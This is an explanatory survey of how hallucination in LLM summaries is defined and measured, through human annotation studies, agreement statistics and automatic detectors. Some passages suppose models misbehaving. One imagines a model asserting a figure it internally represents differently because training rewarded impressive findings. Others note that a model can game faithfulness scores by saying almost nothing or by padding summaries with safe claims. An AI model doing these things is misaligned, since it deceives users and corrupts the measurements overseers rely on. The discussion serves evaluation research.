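# Measuring hallucination in document summarisation, and how it relates to instruction-following and alignment checks

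## What counts as a false statement in a summary

People now routinely use large language models to summarise news stories, clinical notes, contracts and government papers. The summaries read fluently, but some contain statements that the original document does not support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word came into language technology through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers now also apply it to summaries, answers that a model gives from memory, and the actions of software agents.

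### The document as the reference

Hallucinations are convenient to count in summaries because each statement can be checked against the source document. A fact-checker ordinarily has to find out what a company's revenue was to check a statement about it, but if the statement is in a summary of the company's earnings report, the checker needs only that report.

Liu and colleagues argue that any test for hallucination has to fix a reference world model (the facts that count as true), a view function (the part of those facts that the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). In summarisation, all three are about as simple as they can be. The document supplies the facts and counts as complete and authoritative, the model sees all of it, and no outside knowledge may override it. The checker labels each statement in the summary true, false or unknown.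 In their example, an article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against a forecast of $2.3 billion, and the summary states that the company beat expectations. Anyone who can read the article can mark that as false. By contrast, when a model answers from memory who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the official record, and the model sees none of it.

There is also a commercial reason to test models this way. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Vectara's *Cut the Bull: Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* argues that a model's accuracy in summarising indicates how accurate such a product will be when the search results are good. Vectara sells these systems, but the reasoning is sound, although it doesn't cover errors caused by bad search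 results.

Checking a summary against its source takes common sense and some shared background knowledge, but no independent research into the facts. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". Their test does not assess whether the source is right. In one of their examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To agree, the listener has to add up the times and know that those three films make up the trilogy.

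Checking a summary against its source does not test whether the source is true, so a summary that accurately repeats a fraudulent research paper's false claims will pass. Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source document, whether or not the source is accurate, while factuality is agreement between a statement and the world, whether or not the source contains it. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with an article that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but factually wrong, and silently correcting the title would make it factually right but unfaithful. Faithfulness is easier to measure because, as Qi and colleagues point out, general knowledge is much harder to collect and encode than the contents of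 one source.

### Claims, entailment and kinds of hallucination

The remaining definitions use an invented document, which describes a 12-week trial that compared a drug with a placebo in 120 adults with mild asthma. Participants on the drug had 15% fewer asthma attacks than those on placebo, and the investigators conclude that larger trials are needed. A user asks a model to summarise this document in one sentence.

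A good summary would be: "In a 12-week trial in 120 adults with mild asthma, a drug led to 15% fewer attacks than placebo, but the investigators want larger trials." A checker would first split this into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. There are about six here: the length of the trial, the number of adults, their condition, the comparison with placebo, the size of the effect and the call for larger trials. The count is approximate because there is no single correct way to split a sentence. Liu and colleagues treat claim extraction as a design decision that the test's builder should state openly. They also ask that it keep expressions of doubt, since a source can support "X is likely true" without supporting "X is true".

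The checker determines whether the document entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the document is true. Entailed claims can be inferred or paraphrased as well as copied, so the trial document entails "the trial lasted less than four months" even though those words don't appear in it. A claim that isn't entailed is an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the document, and an extrinsic hallucination if the document neither supports nor contradicts it.

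The literature is less consistent than these definitions suggest. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), the human study that made the distinction standard, classified hallucinations by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses terms or ideas that are in the document, and an extrinsic one adds something that is not there. The paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm that he ever held the office. Under the later definition, which requires an intrinsic hallucination to contradict the document, the same error could count as extrinsic because the article neither confirms the claim nor contradicts it.

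*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shifts the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" further. Under its definitions, output is intrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's input, and extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Nearly every error in a summary is then intrinsic, including added claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts. *HalluLens* also separates hallucination from factuality. For example, a model whose training data ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts these newer definitions and notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from two papers may therefore measure different things.

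### Six summaries of the trial

The table compares the good answer with five others the model might have produced. We assume the approval date is correct, although it does not appear in the document.

| Summary | Faithful to the document? | Does what the user asked? |
|---|---|---|
| The good answer above | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence with "50%" in place of "15%" | No: intrinsic hallucination | In length and topic, yes |
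| The same sentence with the drug's true approval date added | No: extrinsic hallucination, but benign | Yes, unless the user ruled out outside information |
| "A study had some results." | Yes | No: it leaves out everything the user needed |
| An accurate account in four sentences | Yes | No: the user asked for one |
| "The drug prevents asthma attacks." | No: it overstates the finding | In length and topic, yes |

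The 50% summary is the easy case because the document contains the right figure, and a checker needs no expertise to see that the summary contradicts it.

The approval date is harder to classify because it does not appear in the source. A benign hallucination is a statement absent from the source that world knowledge or common sense supports, and many readers would welcome it. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may contain such additions, but were willing to accept ones that are true and improve the summary. The formula in Liu and colleagues also leaves the question open. It counts an output as a hallucination only if at least one claim in it is false, and the approval date is false only if the document is treated as so complete that anything it omits is untrue. Otherwise the date is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination. Allowing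 benign additions also makes checking more work, because someone has to look up the date, and the document was supposed to make such outside knowledge unnecessary.

Results can change a lot depending on how such cases are counted. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), people labelled summaries by ten language models, using separate categories for benign hallucinations and for "questionable" ones, on which reasonable people might differ. (Terminology varies here too, as *FaithBench* classes a true addition as benign and not as extrinsic.) For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then current, 49% of summaries contained an unwanted hallucination. Adding the questionable cases raised the figure to 62%, and adding the benign ones raised it to 84%. The model's rank fell from fourth of ten to seventh. These percentages are far higher than in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues deliberately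 picked summaries on which automatic detectors (programs that label a summary as supported or unsupported) disagreed, so the change between definitions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Checkers would probably disagree about the sentence "The drug prevents asthma attacks." Most readers would take it to mean that people who use the drug stop having attacks. The document contradicts that, since participants on the drug had 85 attacks for every 100 in a placebo group of equal size. A weaker reading is nearly right, because if participants on the drug had fewer attacks, it presumably prevented some. The sentence also presents a result from 120 adults with mild asthma as a general fact about the drug. Under the test that Rashkin and colleagues propose, a careful listener would not affirm "According to the document, the drug prevents asthma attacks." But the sentence contains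 no wrong number or invented name, so a checker who looks only for those will pass it.

The summary "A study had some results" is true to the document but useless, because it omits information the reader needed. Checking the summary claim by claim will never reveal an omission, since the missing information isn't in any of the claims. The checker has to start from the document and decide which points mattered, and that depends on the reader. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the 15% more than a journalist who wants to know whether the trial has finished.

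A model can score well on a faithfulness test by saying almost nothing, because it then makes few claims that could be wrong. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges. Its eligibility check disqualifies answers that do not address the request, even if they are faithful.

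### Faithfulness, the request and the model

Instruction-following means doing what the request asks, including keeping to its limits on length, format and content. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) similarly defines it as a model's ability to follow the user's instructions so that the response suits the intended task. Some instructions can be tested more strictly than others. The IFEval benchmark, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, uses only instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. A program that counts sentences would fail the accurate four-sentence summary and pass "A study had some results". An eligibility check might well do the reverse, since the four-sentence summary tells the user what the trial found.

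In ordinary speech, a request for a summary is a request for a faithful one, so the 50% summary breaks an instruction too. Some researchers build this idea into their terms. *AraHalluEval* (2025), a test of Arabic-language models, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for departures from the user's instructions as well as from the context. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, average IFEval into what they call a faithfulness score. Combining faithfulness with instruction-following makes the results hard to interpret. A model could raise its score on that leaderboard by learning to obey word limits, without misstating its sources any less often. The four-sentence summary of the trial would count as unfaithful although every statement in it is correct. Measuring the two separately loses nothing, because anyone who wants a combined score can still calculate one.

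Following instructions can also conflict with staying faithful to the source. If a user in marketing asks for a sentence that makes the drug sound as effective as possible, "The drug prevents asthma attacks" follows the request rather well but is still unfaithful. Bang and colleagues describe a related conflict, in which the source contradicts a well-known fact. A model that prioritises the well-known fact will depart from the source, so someone has to decide whether factual accuracy or faithfulness to the source matters more for the intended use.

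Whether the model is aligned is a question about the model, while the other two questions are about a piece of text. Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend, which includes being honest. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, that much current safety research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition. They explain that this definition focuses on behaviour because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, these systems have.

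None of the six summaries is enough to show whether the model is aligned. Bengio and colleagues distinguish incompetence, which is a failure to assess accurately what is true, from dishonesty. They define dishonesty as an assertion that contradicts the system's own internal assessment, in cases where researchers can find evidence of that assessment by examining the model's workings. A model might write 50% because it lost track of the number. It might also write 50% while still representing the figure internally as 15%, because its training rewarded impressive findings. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a checker with only the document and the summary can't tell which cause produced it. The marketing request is harder still to judge because the user intended the exaggeration and the developer very likely did not. A correct summary doesn't prove alignment either, since it shows only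 that the model behaved as intended once, on one document.

Some papers on summarisation use "alignment" to mean matching statements in a summary to the corresponding passages of the source, which is unrelated to AI alignment. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2020) use it this way in *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment*. In *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024) had people do the matching by hand for summaries that each cover several documents. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) still uses the term in this sense, and its annotators divide a text into propositions and record which of them each summary contains. A high alignment score of this kind does not measure a model's honesty, but the method is relevant to omission because it starts with the document and shows which parts the summary dropped.

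### How the unit changes the rate

A hallucination rate can be the share of summaries, sentences or claims that contain a hallucination, and the choice can change the figure several-fold. Suppose each claim a model writes has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A summary with five claims is free of error with probability 0.96⁵, or about 81.5%, so about 18.5% of such summaries contain at least one hallucination. With twenty claims, the share rises to 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, even though the error rate per claim is the same. In general, if the error rate per claim is *p* and a summary has *n* claims, the share of summaries with an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

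The formula can also convert a published rate per summary into a rate per claim. If 10% of summaries contain an error, then about 2.1% of claims are wrong if the summaries have five claims each, and about 0.5% if they have twenty. A reader therefore needs to know the typical length of the summaries to compare that 10% with a rate from another test.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong. A model that confuses the drug group with the placebo group will get several claims wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, fewer summaries contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. If every flawed summary were wrong in all its claims, a 4% error rate per claim would mean that 4% of summaries contained an error, whatever their length. If no summary contained more than one error, 20% of five-claim summaries and 80% of twenty-claim summaries would contain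 one. The figures of 18.5% and 56%, which assume independence, lie within these ranges, closer to the top.

Test designers count errors in different ways. Jacovi and colleagues fail a whole response if any informative claim lacks support. Bao and colleagues had annotators label passages within a summary, then gave the summary the worst label that any passage received. Both methods suit a reader who will rely on the entire text, and both favour models that write briefly. *AraHalluEval* divides the number of errors by the number of factual units in the output, which makes the comparison between terse and wordy models fairer. However, a model can lower its error rate by padding the summary. The 50% summary of the asthma trial has one wrong claim in six, an error rate of 17%. If the model added five safe remarks, such as that the trial had participants and that some of them took a placebo, the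 rate would fall to 9%, but the user would still believe that the drug halves the number of attacks.

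## Studies in which people mark the errors

Researchers can check whether a summary is faithful by having people read it beside its source and mark whatever the source does not support. This is slow and expensive, but many other measurements depend on it. Developers use the labels to train and test automatic detectors, so mistakes in the labels also affect those measurements.

### The procedure

Researchers first choose the documents. They need a random sample, rather than a hand-picked set, to estimate how often a model errs on documents of that kind. They also have to remove documents that annotators cannot judge fairly. When Bao and colleagues tested their method on 30 summaries, many required knowing European sports terms that the annotators did not know, and many source passages contradicted themselves. The team removed such passages before the main study.

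The annotators then need training. Maynez and colleagues trained theirs in two pilot studies, using documents they did not reuse. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had annotators study standard examples and pass a quiz on difficult ones.

An annotator selects each span (a run of words) that the document does not support, labels it and often writes a reason. Ding and colleagues label whole sentences instead. They found that annotators spend most of their time finding the relevant passage in the document, so their software highlights likely passages when the annotator selects a sentence. Bao and colleagues built a similar tool. Ding and colleagues also have the annotator record whether the sentence states a fact, whether it is ambiguous and whether the document supports it, and their software rejects a final label that does not fit these answers.

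At least two people usually label each summary, and the researchers need a rule for disagreements. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same word. Bao and colleagues had people label alone and then discuss their differences, but encouraged them to keep their original labels when they were confident. In the study by Ding and colleagues, a second annotator reviewed every label, and five language models then judged most of the sentences again. The annotators rechecked every sentence where any model disagreed. This catches mistakes, but GPT-5 was one of the five models and also did best when the team tested detectors on the finished labels, so its score may be inflated.

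### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two annotators agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two people check 100 summaries, with these results:

| | B marks a hallucination | B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks a hallucination** | 6 | 4 |
| **A marks none** | 4 | 86 |

The two annotators agree on 92 summaries out of 100. But each marked only 10, so they would have agreed on about 82 even if they had marked at random. The probability that both would then mark a given summary is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the probability that both would pass it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

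Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa describes the table better than the 92% figure does, since A and B agreed on only 6 of the 14 summaries that at least one of them marked. If each had marked half the summaries and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84. So as models improve and errors become rarer, kappa can fall even if the annotators are just as careful. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement when there are more than two annotators.

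### The 2020 study of BBC news

Maynez and colleagues studied models from before the chatbot era. They drew 500 BBC articles at random from the test portion of a large collection that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. Four neural systems trained on that collection each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article. With the journalists' own summaries, that made 2,500, and three annotators marked each one. The table gives percentages of each writer's 500 summaries. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

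| Writer | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | not checked |

For the last column, annotators looked for evidence in the article, in Wikipedia and through Google. Across the four systems, only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were judged true. BertS2S, the only system first trained on a large body of general text, did best at about 10%. The test was strict, since all three annotators had to judge the entire sentence true, and a correct addition didn't count if the sentence also contained a mistake.

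The journalists' row shows many hallucinations because their sentences introduced the articles and often gave facts that the articles did not repeat. The systems learned from more than 200,000 such pairs, so they learned to add facts too, but without a reporter's knowledge of the events. They did what their developers had trained them to do, which was not what a reader wants from a summary. The journalists had far fewer intrinsic hallucinations than any system, which suggests that errors in representing the article came from the systems themselves rather than from the journalists' sentences.

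The rule for combining labels made a large difference. Under the unanimous rule, about 77% of the 2,000 machine summaries contained a hallucination, but 1,869 (93%) had at least one mark, apparently from any annotator, and so went on to the truth check. Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 for labelling each word as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. Kappa was about 0.9 for the truth check, perhaps because that question had only two possible answers.

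### FaithBench and its hard cases

We can infer little from these rates about later models, which learned from much more text and can follow written requests. *FaithBench* covers ten language models that were current in 2024. Its final version, from 2025, has 750 summaries of 75 short passages. Eleven people, about half graduate students and half machine learning engineers, marked spans in the summaries as unwanted, benign or questionable. Most of them were specialists in detecting hallucinations. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucination, at 40% of summaries, and Qwen2.5-7B the highest, at 73%.

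Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.749 when Bao and colleagues used only the labels "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when they added benign hallucinations as a third category, and to 0.582 when they made questionable ones the third category and counted benign ones as consistent. So even specialists found the borderline cases hard to sort. These figures come from after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. A new team labelling the same summaries might well choose different labels.

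The summaries can't show how common hallucinations are, because of how Bao and colleagues picked them. They ran five detectors over a much larger collection and favoured passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. For example, a model might write 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a hallucination. The detectors might agree on 900, correctly passing 880 faithful summaries and catching 20 bad ones. The other 100 would contain 70 faithful summaries and 30 bad ones. Labelling only those 100 would give a hallucination rate of 30%, when the true rate is 5%.

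Selection can also distort the ranking of models, because the sample leaves out a model's errors when they are so blatant that every detector catches them. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors may not hold for ordinary summaries. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 62% on this set, which must be partly because the set consists of cases detectors find hard.

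Ding and colleagues reused passages from *FaithBench* but replaced its labels, because they thought the categories too vague. They dropped passages that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries, and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. The resulting set has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Their main change was to add a category called "out-dependent", for a sentence that the document alone does not entail but the document and outside knowledge together do. For example, one document describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A summary says he won the Masters Tournament, which is right, but only a reader who knows golf can tell. The expert annotators of *FaithBench* had all missed another case, accepting a statement that the passage was about the 2014 Booker Prize although it gives only the number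 of years the prize had existed.

About 15% of sentences were unfaithful and 9% were out-dependent. The unfaithful share was 6% for GPT-5, 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. With about five sentences per summary, roughly a quarter of GPT-5's summaries would contain an error if errors were independent. The difference between GPT-5 and the older Claude model is too small to rely on, because there were probably only about 150 sentences per model and the difference amounts to four or five sentences. The passages are also still unusually hard, even though nobody selected the new models' summaries for detector disagreement.

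The out-dependent sentences matter for instruction-following because the request told each model to stick to the text of the passage. A model that correctly supplies the year of the Booker Prize from memory has broken that instruction, even if most readers wouldn't mind. Labelling such sentences "faithful" because they are true would hide this. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of sentences in the uncertain categories, about 16%, nearly all of it presumably out-dependent, possibly because models that know more have more to add.

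### Books too long to reread

A novel takes days to read, so annotators cannot reread it to check every claim in a summary, as they could with a 300-word passage. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The researchers chose books nearly all from 2023 or 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, or summaries of them, in training. Five models summarised 26 books, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The readers had a searchable copy of the book and were asked to quote evidence, but were not expected to reread it. Each reader spent about 11 hours on the five summaries of one book and received $200.

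Readers judged 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries faithful, compared with 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral. But only four or five of the 130 summaries (the paper gives both numbers) were entirely faithful, and Claude 3 Opus wrote none of the four that the paper lists by model. A typical summary contains more than 20 claims, so even when nine in ten are faithful, almost every summary can still contain an error.

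The evidence is weaker than in work on short passages. For 107 claims, the readers found nothing to quote for or against them. Some of these judgements rest on an entire book, and one reader complained that the only proper citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole text. Half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers classified needed indirect reasoning to refute, because no single sentence in the book contradicted them. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether a character makes a real effort to face his past. A reader relying on memory may also accept a plausible claim about a scene that never took place, and a keyword search will not always reveal the error.

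Kim and colleagues also found it hard to find two people who had read the same book. They managed it for two of the 26 books, which gave them 115 claims with two labels each. The annotators agreed on 91.3% of these claims, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.621. The kappa formula implies that they would have agreed on about 77% by chance, because most claims were faithful. Individual annotators were at least consistent with themselves, since 46 claims in the first summaries they judged had an equivalent in the last, and both claims in every pair had received the same label.

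People who know the whole book can notice what a summary leaves out or neglects. Checking single claims cannot reveal these faults, and they would not lower a faithfulness score. Readers reported important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and about 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also noticed that the two models with the longest context windows dwelt on the endings of books and neglected the beginnings.

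In *LongNovel* (2026), a newer benchmark of novel summaries, sixteen specialists in Chinese language and literature wrote the reference summaries, with one person drafting each and two others revising it. Two language-technology researchers then marked hallucinated sentences, explained each decision and settled their disagreements by discussion. Summaries come in pairs so that annotators can check the claims in one against the other, which filters out ambiguous or very subjective cases. This should make the labels more reliable, but it probably also excludes claims about theme and character, which the readers in *FABLES* struggled to judge.

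### Crowd workers and the cost to a business

Specialists and devoted readers are scarce, and medical studies need clinicians. Many researchers therefore recruit crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tried this at trivago, a hotel search company that uses language models to write short "highlights" from hotel descriptions and reviews. In one bad case, the highlight for a hotel in Dubai described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

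The researchers ran three pilot studies, recruited 124 native English speakers with good approval records and promised a bonus for careful work. Two workers checked each of the 496 pairs of description and highlight. Every worker also received two test items with obvious errors, and only 24% of the workers passed. Workers marked errors in 42% of the highlights. They marked 20% of highlights as containing information that was not in the description, 19% as misleading and 7% as contradicting the description. The true error rate is probably well below 42%, because when trivago's own experts reviewed 60 of the marked spans, they found no error in 32 of them. Mistaken marks were more common with long descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts as unsupported when they couldn't find them quickly, although the instructions had urged them to use the search function.

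The experts also estimated the consequences of the 28 real errors. They expected no complaints about 13 of them and thought another 13 might lead customers to complain without asking for money back. Only two were serious enough to lead to compensation claims or real damage to the company's reputation. The experts rated information that contradicted the description as the most harmful, followed by information that nobody could check against it. The proportions are rough because there are so few cases, but a plain hallucination rate gives the invented view of the Hudson the same weight as an error no guest would notice.

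The company's request also affected what counted as an error. Trivago wants flattering highlights, so the researchers did not count a phrase such as "a local gem" as a hallucination even when the description did not support it. The same unsupported phrase would count as one in a summary of a safety inspection.

### How much weight a human label can bear

Human evaluations of hallucination may have little in common with one another. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 evaluations, 31 of them of summarisation, from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Annotators sorted texts into categories in 28 evaluations, rated them on a scale in 14 and marked spans in 12. One set of instructions defined the absence of hallucination as "no stuff that is not factual". Twenty-seven evaluations included no measure of agreement between annotators, and only two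 reported low agreement, perhaps because researchers left out poor results. Only about a third described steps to ensure quality, such as a pilot or training, and 12 did not specify who the annotators were.

Recent papers are no more uniform in their methods. For *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), ten students rated from 1 to 5 how well the source supported each turn of a generated podcast, and the researchers averaged the ratings. For *BLooP* (2026), workers at an annotation company in India read 50 articles and chose the more faithful of two summaries for each. Neither an average of 4 out of 5 nor a win in most comparisons can be converted into a hallucination rate, though both are respectable results.

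People who give a single verdict on a whole summary may also be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people pass a summary when most of its sentences are right. The benchmarks they studied had only overall labels, so they asked five language models to score each sentence. They then compared the overall label with the lowest sentence score, which follows the strict definition, and with the average. The average matched the labels better for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

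Mistakes by the models could have caused this, since one wrong judgement changes the lowest score more than it changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the models by hand on 492 sentences and found their error rates low enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled "faithful". Ding and colleagues list HaluEval, one of the two benchmarks with the clearest results, as labelled by ChatGPT, not by people. On the other benchmarks, the reviewer still confirmed 37 of 51 rejected sentences as real errors. On the benchmark with the most such cases, 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models had rejected.

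Having annotators mark spans or sentences reduces this problem, because researchers then use a fixed rule to reach a verdict on the whole summary. The marks also make it easier to trace an error to a passage and judge how serious it is. But, as with the 50% summary of the asthma trial, researchers can't tell from the marks why the model went wrong. Estimating how often current models misstate ordinary documents would also require careful annotators and a random sample, which Maynez and colleagues had, but the systems they studied are now obsolete.

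## Automatic detectors tested against human labels

Annotators can't read every summary from every new model, so researchers also use automatic detectors. Qi and colleagues surveyed 105 automatic evaluation methods. To test a detector, researchers run it on summaries that people have already labelled and count how often its labels match theirs.

### Word overlap

The oldest automatic measures count words. ROUGE, for many years the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and short sequences of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote.

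Suppose the reference is the good 25-word summary of the asthma trial. The faulty version with "50%" in place of "15%" shares 24 of those words, or 96%. If ROUGE counts pairs of adjacent words rather than single words, the faulty version still shares 22 of 24. A faithful paraphrase might share only 9 of the 25 words: "Over twelve weeks, people with mild asthma who took the medicine had 15% fewer attacks than those given a dummy pill; the researchers call for bigger studies." ROUGE therefore gives a much higher score to the summary that more than triples the drug's effect than to the one that reports it correctly.

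Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) argue in *Faithfulness metric fusion* that word overlap tracks human judgements of faithfulness weakly because a few sequences of words carry most of the information and synonyms count as different words. BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can match synonyms. It probably does little to catch a wrong percentage, such as "50%" instead of "15%", because the two appear in similar contexts.

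### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. A detector of this kind uses the source as the first text and the summary as the second, then applies a threshold to the probability to decide whether the source supports the summary. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a test of detectors that need little compute, reports that researchers who tried this in 2019 initially got poor results on summaries from models trained on the standard entailment data. One problem was that those models had been trained on texts much shorter than a news article.

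SummaC (2022) handles long documents by splitting the document and summary into sentences. It scores each document sentence against each summary sentence, then combines the scores. This can miss support that is spread over several document sentences. If a document gave the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films in separate sentences, no single sentence would entail the total of 558 minutes.

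AlignScore (2023), trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, compares the summary with longer chunks of the document. Because few human-labelled examples were available, MiniCheck (2024) trains smaller models on artificial examples written by a large language model.

Vectara's detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Its open version has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have billions. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), nearly all of whom worked at Vectara, disclose in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that HHEM's training data included part of RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people had marked hallucinations. Vectara keeps the other training details confidential.

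### Splitting into claims, and LLM judges

A detector can check a whole summary at once or one claim at a time. In the second method, a language model rewrites the summary as a list of claims. The detector then compares each claim with the document, and the summary fails if any claim lacks support. This shows the user where the error is, but each additional claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will reject about 14% of entirely faithful summaries with five claims and 46% of those with twenty.

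An LLM judge needs no special training. The researcher gives a large language model the document, the summary and a definition of hallucination, and asks for a verdict, often with an explanation first. The judge can also work through a list of claims. An LLM judge costs more per summary than a small entailment model, and its verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt.

Some detectors work without comparing the summary with its source. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning sign. Other methods analyse the model's internal values while it writes. These methods relate more closely to honesty, but *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* points out that researchers can't see those values in models available only through a company's API.

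### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when most summaries are faithful. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses a test set of 558 news summaries, of which 89.8% are faithful. A detector that labelled every summary faithful would be 89.8% accurate on this set but would miss every hallucination.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging two rates. Sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes:

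balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The program that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. One version of MiniCheck reached 69.9% on that set and 74.3% on a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

### Four datasets compared

Tamber and colleagues ran the main detectors on four datasets with human labels. AggreFact contains summaries by models from before ChatGPT. RAGTruth contains summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from 2023. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and *FaithBench* uses deliberately difficult articles. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for some of the detectors.

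| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large), whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| HHEM-2.1, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| HHEM-2.1, by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters), whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini as judge, prompt from FACTS | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
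| GPT-4o as judge, step-by-step prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o had the highest average balanced accuracy in the comparison, 77.4%, which means it would get more than a fifth of its verdicts wrong on a set with equal numbers of good and bad summaries. On *FaithBench*, the best result was 68.8%, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. That is higher than the 62% that Bao and colleagues reported, but Tamber and colleagues included newer judges and left out the benign and questionable cases, which are the hardest to classify.

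Bao and colleagues chose the *FaithBench* articles partly because HHEM, GPT-4o and other detectors disagreed about them, so the *FaithBench* column may understate how well those detectors perform. AlignScore was not used in the selection, but its verdicts on whole summaries were still no better than guesses.

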